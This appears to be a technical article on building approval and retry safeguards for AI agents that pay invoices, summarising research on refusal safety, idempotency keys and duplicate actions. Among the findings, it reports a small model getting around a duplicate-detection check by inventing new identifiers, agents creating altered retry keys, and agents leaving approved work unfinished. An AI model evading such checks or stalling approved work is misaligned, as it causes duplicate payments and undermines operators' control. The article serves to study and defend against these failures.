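The Council of the EU's text of the proposed Payment Services Regulation would allow conditional approval of payment batches. A business could agree with its bank to authorise a batch before the bank checks whether the payees' names match their account numbers. The bank could then execute a payment without asking again only in cases that the contract allows, which can include a match, a near match or a technical failure of the checking service. A clear mismatch isn't on the list, so the bank would need further input from the business.

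An approver can withdraw an approval only until the executor dispatches the action. Similarly, under European payment law, a payer generally can't revoke an ordinary payment order once her bank has received it. If the manager changes her mind before dispatch, the system has to withdraw the approval that the executor reads. Telling the agent "don't pay it after all" isn't enough, because the executor may never receive that message. Removing one invoice from an approved batch changes the batch's hash, so the remaining payments need a new approval.

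### Two obligations that follow from a decision

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures two obligations: rejected work must never take effect, and approved work must get done. The second is needed because an agent that never pays anyone makes no unapproved payments but is useless.

"Refusal safety" is the obligation to stop rejected work. It forbids any effect that the latest decision denies, from the moment of that decision, even if the agent later reverses the effect. An agent that pays a rejected invoice and then recovers the money has still breached refusal safety.

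"Bounded authorization completeness" is the obligation to finish every approved action within a set time limit, provided that the approval still stands, the action is still possible and its conditions still hold. Without the limit, an agent could postpone an approved payment forever without violating the obligation.

The formula for pending work takes the actions that the latest decision authorises and removes those that are demonstrably complete. If the manager approves invoices 1187 and 1188 and the bank confirms 1187, 1188 is still pending. If she then withdraws her approval of 1188, nothing is pending. The completeness formula marks each eligible action yes or no and requires a yes for all of them, so an agent that pays nine of ten approved invoices fails.

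Deng and colleagues show why both measures are necessary with two artificial agents on 100 test cases. One did nothing, so it prevented all 100 rejected effects but completed none of the approved work. The other executed everything, so it completed all the approved work but prevented none of the rejected effects.

### What happened in models, toolkits and workflows

The study looked for failures in three places: the model that chooses a tool call, the toolkit that pauses and resumes the call, and the surrounding workflow that acts on the approver's answer. In the model tests, an agent handled orders for a simulated shop, using tools from the τ-bench Retail benchmark. Each of three models ran 100 cases twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a rejection. The researchers checked the shop's records rather than relying on the agent's account or another model's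 judgement.

The models completed 293 of 300 approved cases (96 of 100 for GPT-6.1-Sol, 97 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 100 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). None of the 300 rejected cases produced the rejected effect. This is encouraging, but with 100 rejected cases per model, each model's true failure rate could still be up to about 3.7%.

Only some of the seven unfinished cases were plain mistakes. In one, GPT-6.1-Sol carried out an approved cancellation but asked again about a second cancellation that the user had also approved. In another, it found a price difference on an exchange and asked the user to confirm, as a careful employee might. Deng and colleagues count both cases as unfinished but distinguish justified questions from lost work.

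In 3,300 further approved runs, the models left 68 incomplete, or about 2%. GPT-6.1-Sol accounted for 44 of these, Claude Haiku 5.5 for 18 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for six. When the prompt restated the exact scope of the approval, GPT-6.1-Sol's completions on a set of 30 tasks rose from 142 to 150 out of 150, but the improvement came from three tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no clear benefit.

Toolkits lost much more approved work. In these tests the researchers kept the proposed calls and the decisions fixed, so the model's choices couldn't explain the losses. In each of three tasks on Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), the agent proposed two cancellations and the user approved both. When both approvals went back in one reply, ADK carried out only one cancellation, in every task and with all three models. It carried out both when the approvals went back separately.

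CrewAI omitted the approved effect in 336 of 672 approved runs. It had saved the approval and the business data, but when it resumed after certain pauses in parallel or branching work, it did not schedule the approved step. When the researchers repaired this in a copy of the code, all 672 approved effects occurred. The original code had stopped the effect in all 672 rejected runs, so testing only rejections would not have revealed the fault.

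Agno, another toolkit, made the more dangerous error of executing transfers that the user's approval no longer covered. In a simulated bank, a user approved a transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another payment then used money needed for the reserve, but Agno still executed the transfer in all four such runs with each model. In a different test, the user withdrew approval for one transfer and approved another instead. Agno sent the old transfer in four runs with each model because it executed the stored approval before processing the new message.

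Deng and colleagues found no comparable losses in smaller tests of OpenAI's Agents SDK, LangGraph and a toolkit called Mastra.

The third part of the study ran public workflows built with n8n, a program for connecting online services. Of the 100 workflows selected, all with an approval step, 59 allowed a fair comparison between "Approve" and "Reject". In 55 of these, "Reject" stopped the action. In the other four, the action went ahead. Three never checked the answer, so one sent a customer a reply, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. The fourth took its rejection route but then recorded the status as "Approved", and changing that word to "Pending" fixed the problem.

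A company can't use the percentages to predict how often its own agent will fail, because Deng and colleagues chose model cases that looked risky and workflows whose approval steps they could interpret. CrewAI's many runs reused 42 original proposals, and exactly half failed, probably because of particular combinations of settings rather than a random fault. The results come from particular versions, such as CrewAI 1.15.37 and ADK 2.14.0, and later releases may behave differently. All the effects took place in copies or intercepted services, so the study shows little about delays at a real bank. The Agno setup also varied between models, so its results are a poor basis for comparing the models.

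The study is much stronger as evidence that these faults exist, because a single reproducible case is enough to show that a saved approval can fail to produce a payment, or that a visible "Reject" button can have no effect.

### A test for builders

A builder can run the same kind of paired test in a bank's test environment. She makes two identical copies of the system with invoice 1187 awaiting a decision, approves it in one and rejects it in the other. She then looks at the bank's test account and ignores what the agent reports. The approved copy should show one payment of 4,800 euros and the rejected copy should show none. The harder cases need tests too:

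| What happens in the test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The manager approves two invoices in one reply | Both payments go out |
| She approves one invoice and rejects another | Only the approved payment goes out |
| The system restarts while it waits for her approval | The payment goes out after she approves it |
| One digit of the account number changes after approval | No payment, and a new request for approval |
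| The balance falls below the agreed minimum after approval | No payment, and a new request for approval |
| She withdraws one payment before dispatch and approves another | Only the newly approved payment goes out |
| The approval expires before dispatch | No payment |

Each of these tests should run several times, because a model may choose different calls from the same starting point. They should also run again after every change to the model, the prompt or the toolkit. Inspecting the design is a weak substitute, because all four faulty n8n workflows had an approval step in the right place and would have passed a check that looked only for its presence.

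## How does an idempotency key stop an action from happening twice?

Before 14:03 the company could be confident that it hadn't paid invoice 1187. At 14:04:40 the executor has heard nothing from the bank about the invoice. The request or the reply may have been lost, or the bank may still be processing the payment, and the company can't tell which. The engineer Pat Helland calls this wait between request and answer "the point of confusion" in *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition*, a 2012 article in ACM Queue.

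An acknowledgement from an intermediary doesn't show that the action was completed. Helland writes that you can't tell from a parcel's arrival in Memphis whether your grandmother will get her chocolates. Similarly, a payment gateway's confirmation that it received a request isn't evidence that the bank has paid.

### At most once, at least once, exactly once

When a request times out, the executor can give up or try again. If it gives up, each payment happens at most once, but some never happen. If it repeats each request until the bank confirms, each payment happens at least once, but some happen twice. Suppose ten payments time out in a month and the bank had made six of them. Giving up leaves four suppliers unpaid, and trying again pays six suppliers twice.

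AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, a page of design advice from Amazon's cloud business, describes at-most-once and at-least-once execution as relatively simple. Exactly-once execution is harder because the service must recognise a repeated request. AWS recommends at-most-once execution, with retries turned off, for steps that charge a card or send a one-off text message, and at-least-once execution for calls that accept an idempotency key.

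A better retry rule at the company can't solve this, because the missing information is at the bank. The network doesn't help much either; Helland jokes that the only delivery guarantee you can count on is "zero or more times". Brooker (2014), writing about message queues that promise exactly-once delivery, suspects that no general solution exists for all side effects, because each added layer of protection has a gap of its own. He says the simplest approach that works well in practice is to make a task have the same effect however many times it runs.

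The sender repeats the request until it gets an answer, and the receiving service acts on it only once. Helland's example is a $1 billion withdrawal, which becomes idempotent when the request is to process "withdrawal XYZ" only if nobody has processed it yet. The idempotency key is "XYZ". Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that resending a request with the same key until the service answers has exactly one effect, if the service honours keys.

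*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a service that ignores the key can still repeat the action, whatever guarantee the sender's software offers. A builder therefore has to check the bank's documentation before relying on a key.

### What the receiving service does

A bank that accepts keys could handle each request roughly like this:

```
handle(client, key, request):
    if key is missing: return error 400
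    fp = fingerprint(request)

    # look up the key and reserve it in one indivisible step
    is_new = insert_if_absent(client, key, fp, state = "running")

    if not is_new:
        saved = read(client, key)
        if saved.fp != fp:            return error 422
        if saved.state == "running":  return error 409
        return saved.result

    begin transaction
        result = make_payment(request)
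        save(client, key, state = "done", result)
    commit
    return result
```

The server first looks up the key and, if it is new, reserves it. The lookup and reservation have to be a single step, like the compare-and-set that protects approvals. Otherwise, two copies of the request arriving together could both trigger a payment.

If the key already exists, the server compares the new request's fingerprint with the original's. A fingerprint is usually a hash of the request, like the one that ties an approval to a proposal. If the fingerprints differ, the sender has used an old key for a different payment, and the server refuses the new request.

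The server then makes the payment and saves the result in one transaction. Otherwise, a crash between the two steps would leave a payment with no record of it under the key. Because the two steps succeed or fail together, an entry still marked "running" after a crash means the payment was never completed, so the server can clear the entry and start again. It must first make sure that the original process has stopped, because a slow process might still finish.

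This is enough if both accounts are in the same database. If the supplier uses another bank, the first bank has to send the payment on, and the same uncertainty arises there. The first bank then needs a second key, which it stores and reuses in the same way. Helland warns that a service may pass the work to another service without the caller knowing.

For invoice 1187, the executor resends the stored request at 14:05 with the original key:

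| What happened to the first request | What the bank does with the second | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | Finds no such key, pays and confirms | One |
| The bank paid, but the reply got lost | Finds the key and returns the saved confirmation | One |
| The bank is still working on it | Returns error 409, so the executor waits and resends | One |
| It arrives late, after the second request | Pays on the second, then returns the saved result to the first | One |

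The executor doesn't need to know which row it is in.

### The draft internet standard

Jena and Dalal's draft describes a common way to send idempotency keys over HTTP, the protocol that programs use to communicate with web services. Version 07 expired in April 2026. Version 08, which added Dmitrii Tishkin as a third author, appeared on 22 October 2026 and expires on 25 April 2027. The draft is still a working document, not a standard.

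Under Jena and Dalal's rules, the client must use a unique key and never reuse it for a request with different contents. The server must publish its own rules for keys, including any expiry policy. The draft also assigns an HTTP status code to each of the main errors:

| Code | Meaning | What the executor should do for invoice 1187 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | The service requires a key and the request has none | Correct the program, which should have sent the stored key |
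| 409 | The service is still processing a request with this key | Wait, then resend the same request with the same key |
| 422 | The key belongs to a request with different contents | Stop and find out what changed |

An executor that reacts to a 422 by generating a new key defeats the protection, because the first payment may have gone through.

The draft lets a service fingerprint the whole request or only selected parts. Fingerprinting the whole request is safer for payments. A bank that fingerprinted only the amount and the invoice number would treat a request with a different account number as a repeat and return the old confirmation. The company might then believe the money had gone to the new account.

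Jena and Dalal recommend long random keys partly for security. If a company used the invoice number as its key, an outsider could guess "1187" and might retrieve another customer's saved result. Their draft advises services to look up each saved result by the client's identity as well as the key, as the pseudocode does.

There is no settled rule for what a server should return when it receives a repeated request. Version 07 of the draft called for the earlier result, "success or an error". Version 08 instead calls for a response consistent with the user's intent having been carried out, though a note in the draft lists that wording as still open for discussion. Existing services also differ in what they return.

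### Stripe's rules

The payment company Stripe runs two versions of its interface, with different rules for keys. In version 1, according to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the service saves the status code and body of the first response once it has begun to execute the request. It returns that response to every repeat with the same key, even if it was a server error, unless the parameters have changed, in which case it returns an error. Stripe saves nothing if the request fails validation or conflicts with another one in progress, so the client can retry it.

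Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells clients to treat a server error (code 500) as indeterminate, because the operation may have had effects before it failed. Repeating the request with the same key returns the saved error, and a new key might cause a second payment. The company has to look up the payment, check Stripe's dashboard and watch for Stripe's notifications about new payments. Stripe also recommends attaching a local identifier to each object. If the executor attaches the proposal number for invoice 1187, the company can later match a payment to it even if no confirmation came back.

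Version 1 may delete keys after 24 hours, and it treats a request with a deleted key as new. Suppose the executor first sends the payment at 14:03 on a Friday, and somebody notices the unknown outcome at 9:00 on Monday. Almost 67 hours have passed, so pressing "retry" could pay the supplier again even with the correct key. Stripe tells clients to stop retrying after 24 hours, even with a new key, and to reconcile, which means using other records to establish what happened. If that fails, they should contact Stripe before repeating anything. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) likewise says that an expired key does not justify a retry by an agent.

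In version 2, described in Stripe's *API v2 overview*, a key works for 30 days. If the first attempt failed or only partly succeeded, Stripe responds to a repeat by running the failed work again and returning an updated response. The Monday retry would therefore be safe. Nuvei, a payment provider, keeps responses for only fifteen minutes, so a payment sent at 14:03 is protected until about 14:18. Ripple's *Idempotency* describes a service that replays only successes and deletes the entry after a failure.

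The executor therefore needs to store the time of its first attempt and the length of the service's window, and to block automatic retries once the window closes. It also needs a rule for definite refusals. If version 1 of Stripe's API has saved a refusal, it returns that refusal for every retry with the same key until Stripe deletes the key, so a later attempt needs a new key. The safest way to issue one is through a new proposal, after the executor has evidence that the first payment failed.

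### Making the key for an agent

The system should create the key once, when it stores the proposal, and send it with every attempt. A random identifier is enough. For invoice 1187, the corrected proposal gets its own key, which is stored in the same database row as the account number and the amount. If the executor crashes at 14:04 and restarts at 14:10, it reads the same key from that row.

Stripe's software libraries can generate idempotency keys automatically and reuse them for their own retries, but Stripe tells developers to save a key themselves if the application retries in separate calls or after restarting. The automatic keys protect against a brief network fault but not a crash, because the restarted program would make a new call with a new key.

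The model shouldn't choose the key. Li tested agents on simulated services, some of which finished a request only after the agent had stopped waiting. When the services accepted keys, agents reused the original key in 432 retries, and none produced a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% produced duplicates. In two cases the agent made a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and the action was duplicated both times. Li recommends that the surrounding software assign one key to each intended action and use it in place of any key the model supplies on a retry.

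*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) found worse results with a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, using a tool that required an identifier for each operation. In a variant with preset identifiers, the tool flagged repeated work three times, and each time the model got around the check by using a new identifier. Harmful actions occurred in 5 of 17 runs with the tool enforcing identifiers, compared with 6 of 17 without it. This was a small pilot with one model and one prompt, so it is weak evidence of how often stronger models would do the same. But an accounts department has no reason to take the risk, since the executor can attach the key without the agent seeing it.

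Some designs tie the key to the approval. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), an authorisation contains a fixed number of slots, and the system computes each key from the slot and the tool. If a manager authorised three monthly payments, each would have its own key, and a crash during the second couldn't use up the authorisation for the third. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) hashes an action identifier together with the contents of the request. Xu's full system produced no repeated effects in 200 crash and replay tests, compared with 117 for each of three simpler versions. The versions differed in several safeguards, so these results don't isolate the effect of the key.

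### Testing a common recipe

Many designs compute the key from the request and store nothing. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use this formula:

key = hash(agent, action type, payload, time bucket)

The payload is the set of arguments, and a time bucket is a fixed interval, such as the hour from 14:00 to 15:00. The advantage is that any copy of the program can recompute the key without a database. Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper calculates the key once and passes it to each retry, which is sound. Problems arise when a restarted program, or an agent that makes the call again, recalculates the key.

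With buckets of one hour, three ordinary events go wrong:

| Event | Keys | Money paid | Correct amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executor sends invoice 1187 at 14:03, crashes, and sends it again at 15:01 | Two, because the hour changed | 9,600 euros | 4,800 euros |
| The agent adds 500 euros to a prepaid postage account at 10:10 and, after a large mailing, another 500 at 10:40 | One, because nothing changed | 500 euros | 1,000 euros |
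| The agent sends invoice 1187 at 14:03 and again at 14:05, with the reference "Inv. 1187" in place of "Invoice 1187" | Two, because the payload changed | 9,600 euros | 4,800 euros |

The first row applies if the bank had paid before the crash, and the third applies if it had paid before the repeat. The problem in the second row is the hardest to notice, because the service returns the saved confirmation of the first payment and the agent reports that both payments succeeded.

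A longer bucket catches more retries but is also more likely to merge identical payments that were meant to be separate. If the first attempt is equally likely to fall anywhere in a bucket of B seconds, a retry t seconds later lands in the next bucket with probability t/B, as long as t is less than B. For a retry after 100 seconds, that is 33% with five-minute buckets, 2.8% with one-hour buckets and about 0.1% with one-day buckets. But a one-day bucket treats any two identical payments on the same day as one.

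Dropping the time from the key altogether doesn't solve the problem either. Trofimov and Novikov studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed partway and the agent then did damage while recovering. They checked which actions a key made only from the call's contents would have caught. In the strictest version of the test, the key matched 96 of 113 duplicated actions (85%). Most of the misses came from one task, in which the model kept saving the same address under new names. In the wider sample of partly completed runs, the key also matched 250 actions that the task required, such as putting a product back into a shopping cart after clearing it.

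Such recipes are still common. The system in *Agent-First Tool API* computes keys from selected input fields and by default treats a match within 24 hours as a duplicate. A developer library from AWS can similarly compute keys from all or part of the request. Leaving out the free-text reference would fix the third row of the table, but no choice of fields would help with the postage account, because the two requests are the same in every field and only the person asking knows that both are genuine. Featonby (2021), in Amazon's *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs*, makes this argument about customers who may want two identical virtual servers, and says that Amazon prefers an identifier supplied by the caller.

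### What a key can't catch

An idempotency key prevents one intended action from happening twice. If the account number on the proposal is wrong, the key won't stop the company from paying the wrong account once. In Trofimov and Novikov's sample, 6 of the 30 harmful recoveries involved a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, and a content-based key would not have fully prevented any of those 6.

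A second proposal for the same invoice also gets through. If the supplier sends a reminder with another copy of invoice 1187, the agent might treat it as a new bill and propose paying it again. The new proposal has its own key, so the bank treats it as a separate payment. The manager might notice the duplicate, but her deputy might open the second request instead.

The company can catch this with a rule in its own database, which allows only one active payment for each combination of supplier, invoice number and instalment:

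```
unique (supplier_id, invoice_number, instalment)
where state is one of: proposed, awaiting decision, approved,
                       dispatched, outcome unknown, succeeded
```

The database enforces the rule when it stores a proposal, so two copies of the agent can't both add one. When a corrected proposal replaces an earlier one, the system marks the old one as superseded in the same transaction. If a payment is rejected, expires, fails or is compensated, the invoice becomes available for another attempt, because the company may still owe the money.

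Including "outcome unknown" matters most here because a check that looks only for settled invoices would find nothing at 14:05. Invoice 1187 stays blocked to new proposals until somebody establishes what happened, but the executor can still resend the original request with its original key. The company needs both the rule and the key, because the rule stops a second payment from starting but can't make a retry of the first one safe.

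A duplicate instalment could come in under a new instalment number, so the database also needs to check that the total of all active payments for an invoice doesn't exceed the amount due. If the company has paid 3,000 of the 4,800 euros, the database can accept a second payment of 1,800 but should refuse a third. It has to lock the invoice while it adds up the payments, or two proposals could both be checked against the same total and pass.

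The rule depends on clean data. The program will treat "1187", "INV-1187" and "01187" as three invoices unless it converts them to one form. Some suppliers restart their numbering each year, so the combination may also have to include the invoice date. Payments made by hand on the bank's website must go into the same database, or the rule won't cover them. The rule also won't catch a duplicate if the agent misreads the number as 1137. For such cases, the policy check can look for another recent payment of the same amount to the same supplier and show it to the manager. It shouldn't block the payment, because many suppliers send the same bill every month.

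## What do AI agents do when they cannot tell whether an action happened?

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment of invoice 1187 only if the bank accepts keys. If it doesn't, the company has to decide at 14:04:40 whether to send the payment again. In the design described so far, the executor follows a fixed rule for this decision, but an agent that calls the bank's service directly has to decide for itself.

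Li tested how agents handle such cases in an environment called LIMBO, which simulates six services: billing, email, social media, support tickets, a database and software deployment. The tasks are routine office work, such as charging two or three customers for an invoice and notifying finance. Each instruction ends with a request that every action happen exactly once. An agent can look up records, wait on a simulated clock or ask a simulated human operator. It finishes by reporting a status and listing any operations it is unsure about.

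In most runs, the test software caused one of twelve faults in a chosen request. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Fault | What the agent sees | What has actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lost request | Timeout | Nothing |
| Lost reply | Timeout | The action took effect |
| Late request | Timeout | Nothing yet, but the action takes effect 90 seconds after sending (in a second version, 40 seconds to two hours after) |
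| Misleading error | Server error (code 500) | The action took effect |
| Partial batch | Timeout | The first half of the batch took effect |
| Redelivery | Success | The network delivered the request twice, and it took effect twice |

The remaining faults are a server error after which nothing has happened and four clear refusals, such as a rate limit.

Li ran nine models from five companies in a simple program that passes tool calls to the services. Some of the models also ran in GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which are production harnesses (the software wrapped around a model). Li graded 25,930 runs against a ledger of actual effects. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it, because the customer still paid twice.

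The idea of comparing identical timeouts with different hidden outcomes comes from Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), which used 81 software engineering tasks. According to Li, the five models Sun tested retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose the bank doesn't accept keys. The company checks the bank's list of payments before trying again, as a careful clerk would:

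| Time | What the company sees | World A: the first request was lost | World B: the first request is stuck in a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:00 | It sends the payment | Nothing paid | Nothing paid |
| 14:04:40 | The request times out | Nothing paid | Nothing paid |
| 14:05:00 | The bank's list shows no payment | Nothing paid | Nothing paid |
| 14:05:10 | It sends the payment again and the bank confirms | 4,800 euros paid | 4,800 euros paid |
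| 14:20:00 | No new message | 4,800 euros paid | The first request gets through, so 9,600 euros paid |

Li's first proposition is that no amount of checking can rule out the double payment if the first request may still land. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any retry rule that always gets the supplier paid in World A within some time limit, say 30 minutes.
2. The first request never takes effect in World A, so the only way to pay is to send another. The rule must therefore send a second request within 30 minutes.
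3. In World B, let the first request land after those 30 minutes plus however long the bank's records take to show a payment. Until then, every check gives the same result as in World A.
4. A rule that depends only on what the company sees must act the same way in both worlds. It sends the second request in World B too, and the supplier gets paid twice when the first one lands.

The rule produces a duplicate whenever δ > T + λ, where T is the time limit, λ is the lag in the records and δ is the delay after the timeout. Checking ten times doesn't prevent this, because the delay can outlast the tenth check. A rule that retries only some of the time produces fewer duplicates but leaves more suppliers unpaid. If it pays the supplier in 70% of World A cases, by the same reasoning it produces duplicates in at least 70% of World B cases.

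The second proposition is the earlier result that resending a request with the same key until the service answers has exactly one effect. It also holds in World B, because the stuck request and the retry carry the same key, so at most one of them can have an effect.

This proof assumes that the service handles keys properly while a request is still in progress. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) models a service that looks only for keys of completed requests. A retry can then take effect before the first request, which still takes effect later because the service doesn't check its key again. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) reports a related gap in working software. The program saves an event in one transaction and completes the key's entry in another, so a retry after a lost database confirmation could record the event twice. The researchers found this gap by reading the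 code and did not see a duplicate in their runs.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) states that a retry is justified if a valid idempotency key protects it, or if evidence establishes that the first attempt has ended without an effect and can't take effect later. An empty list of payments doesn't establish this, because the first payment could still go through.

### When the model matters

Li's results depend heavily on whether a quick check can reveal what happened. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate:

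| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | 0.5% | 18% |
| Misleading error | 8% | 47% |
| Late request | 56% | 70–71% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models usually checked whether the first action had happened before repeating it. This works when only the reply was lost, because the action is already in the records. The weaker models, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, were more likely to repeat an action that had already taken effect. Li left GPT-4.1 out of the pooled figures because it completed only 87% of its planned runs.

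When the request had never taken effect, agents completed the task in 99% of runs and caused duplicates in 0.6%, so the frontier models' good results don't come from simply refusing to retry.

When requests took effect late, the same habit of checking led agents to create duplicates. In 297 runs the agent resent the request within a minute of the timeout, and 69% of these produced a duplicate. In another 123 the agent waited at least a minute before resending, and every one produced a duplicate. Nearly all of those 123 involved records that update slowly. The agents waited for the documented lag to pass, counting from the error, but the first request hadn't taken effect yet, so the records couldn't show it. In the 84 runs where the agent never resent the request, 99% ended with exactly one effect.

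When a request is redelivered, the agent receives a success message and has no reason to check for a duplicate, so only an idempotency key sent with the first request can prevent one.

Li also estimated how much of the explainable variation in duplicates came from the model and from the service's contract (what the service guarantees about its requests). For faults that a check can resolve, the model accounted for 53% and the contract for 30%. For late requests and redelivery, the shares were 8% and 81%, respectively. The choice of harness hardly mattered in either case.

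The choice of model still matters, despite the 8%. GPT-6 Astra duplicated the action in 25% of late-request runs, compared with 72% for Grok 4.7. In one of its successful runs, GPT-6 Astra found no sign of its LinkedIn post and asked the operator instead of posting again. A better model can recognise that it doesn't have enough information to retry, but it still can't finish the task safely by itself.

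Telling agents to act exactly once also helped. When Li removed this instruction, duplicates on faults that a check can resolve rose from 29% to 51% for weaker models and from 4% to 7% for frontier models. Even with the instruction, late requests caused duplicates in more than half the runs. Li found no sign that agents took more care with irreversible actions. They repeated emails and comments without checking in 9.6% of ambiguous cases and reversible actions in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

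### Records that lag, and asking a person

Agents that checked the records after a lost reply and then resent the request caused duplicates in 0.8% of cases when the records updated immediately and 13.4% when updates lagged. Telling agents about the lag helps them avoid duplicates. In a separate test, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% when Li removed every mention of the lag from the tool descriptions.

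When a service gave agents no way to check whether an action had happened, they asked the operator in 87% of the cases where it had taken effect or was about to, and the duplicate rate was 13%. The rate was higher for unprotected actions that agents could look up, at 28% with up-to-date records and 31% with lagging ones. Agents that can look up a record tend to trust it, even when it can't show whether the action happened.

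The operator in these tests saw the true outcome of every failed request and always reported it honestly. A finance manager may see only the list of payments that the agent sees, so asking her helps only if she can phone the bank.

The way a query reports a missing outcome may also affect what agents do. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) tested models on payment cases in which a merchant must decide whether to ship goods before a customer's payment has settled. Agents could query an authoritative source, which returned "unknown" until the payment had settled or failed. Three Gemini models used this query in 99.6% of runs and took an irreversible action too early in only 0.4%. These results contrast sharply with those for Li's late requests, perhaps because an agent that reads "unknown" has a reason to wait, whereas one that sees an empty list may take it as proof that nothing happened. But the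 models and tasks were different, each model was tested on only 86 cases, and the prompt explained that a submitted payment has no outcome at first.

Waiting for certainty can cost money when the outcome arrives after the shipping deadline, as it did in some of Sharma's cases. In those cases, a program that always waited for the payment to be final before shipping lost an average of $245 per case compared with a program that knew the outcome in advance.

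### Keys on every action

In LIMBO's original services, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed protection accepted a key. Li then changed the services so that all eleven did. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs without further prompting, and the overall duplicate rate across four models fell from 28% to 4%. Late requests caused duplicates in 9% of runs, down from 61%, and redelivery caused them in 7%, down from 74%. The remaining duplicates came from the missing and changed keys described earlier. When software attached the keys automatically, 99% of runs had exactly the required effects.

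*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) shows that an idempotency key achieves little if the service does not honour it. The study ran two small Llama models on twelve tasks in which the reply to a completed action got lost. Adding keys to every such action reduced duplicates only from 53% to 45% of trials, because just three of the services honoured them. Those three had no duplicates. On five tasks without such protection, all 400 trials produced a duplicate. Sanjana Gopnal Swamy's *IdempotencyBench* (2026), which Li cites, used scripted programs instead of models and similarly argues that exactly-once behaviour comes from the software that executes actions, not from prompting.

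A model that has a valid key may fail to use it. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a timed-out request, its original key and a second key that offered no protection. Luna reused the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second key a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. A stray key could easily appear in an agent's tool log, which is another reason to let the executor attach keys where the model can't change them.

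### Waiting and hidden retries

Li's first proposition allows one way to find out without keys. If the company knows the longest possible delay, it can wait that long, plus the lag in the records, and then check. Suppose the bank guarantees that no payment takes effect more than five minutes after sending, and its list of payments lags by two minutes. The executor sent the payment at 14:03, so a check at 14:10 will show whether it went through.

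Li tested this with software that held back each retry for a fixed time and then checked the records:

| Method | Exactly-once runs, 90-second delay | Exactly-once runs, delays of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average time per run with varied delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
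| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys everywhere, attached by software | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

When the delay was short and known, waiting worked slightly better than idempotency keys, because agents sometimes undermined the keys. When delays varied, even an hour's wait was too short in 18% of cases. Li chose the range of delays, so the exact percentages wouldn't apply to a real bank. But a fixed wait always leaves some risk if the delay has no upper limit, and few services publish a limit.

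Many client libraries automatically resend a request after a timeout without reporting this to the program that called them. When Li added this behaviour, the share of runs in which the action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because when a reply was lost, the library repeated the action before the model saw any error. Builders should switch off these retries for any action without an idempotency key.

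For invoice 1187, the right step after the timeout therefore depends on what the bank offers:

| What the bank offers | Next step |
|---|---|
| It honours keys, including for requests in progress | Resend with the original key |
| It gives a final status for each request and distinguishes "pending" from "never happened" | Query until the status is final, and resend only after "never happened" |
| It guarantees a maximum delay | Wait for the delay plus the lag, check, and resend only if there is no payment |
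| It offers only a list of recent payments | Don't resend, and have an employee contact the bank |

### Software that checks before it retries

Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper, a layer of software between the agent and its tools, that controls retries instead of the model. After an unclear reply, the wrapper pauses and checks whether the intended result exists. It reports success if the result exists and retries with the same idempotency key if it doesn't. If the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again.

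The test of the wrapper used 300 runs of one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks. The first task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the second was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. All the wrapped runs at that level counted as successful, including the 20% with a duplicate, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the duplicates.

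The comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the unwrapped agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out keys. In a separate test on the first task, a version that checked but never retried completed more tasks than the full wrapper and had duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for the unwrapped agent. Checking seems to provide most of the benefit, and retrying adds a new chance of error.

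Li reproduced the checking part of this wrapper and found almost no gain for frontier models, which already check. Claude Opus 5.5 produced exactly the required effects in 77% of runs with or without it. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash improved only from 59% to 62% with the checking part, but reached 76% with a more elaborate "guard" that also attached idempotency keys where possible, checked again after the documented lag, and blocked repeats it couldn't verify.

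The guard made one strong model, GPT-6 Sol, perform worse. Its message told the agent that the guard would check before any identical retry. With the guard, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of late-request runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate in those runs rose from 50% to 71%. The guard was no better than the model at detecting requests still in transit. Software of this kind should tell the agent that the outcome is unknown without suggesting that a check will settle it.

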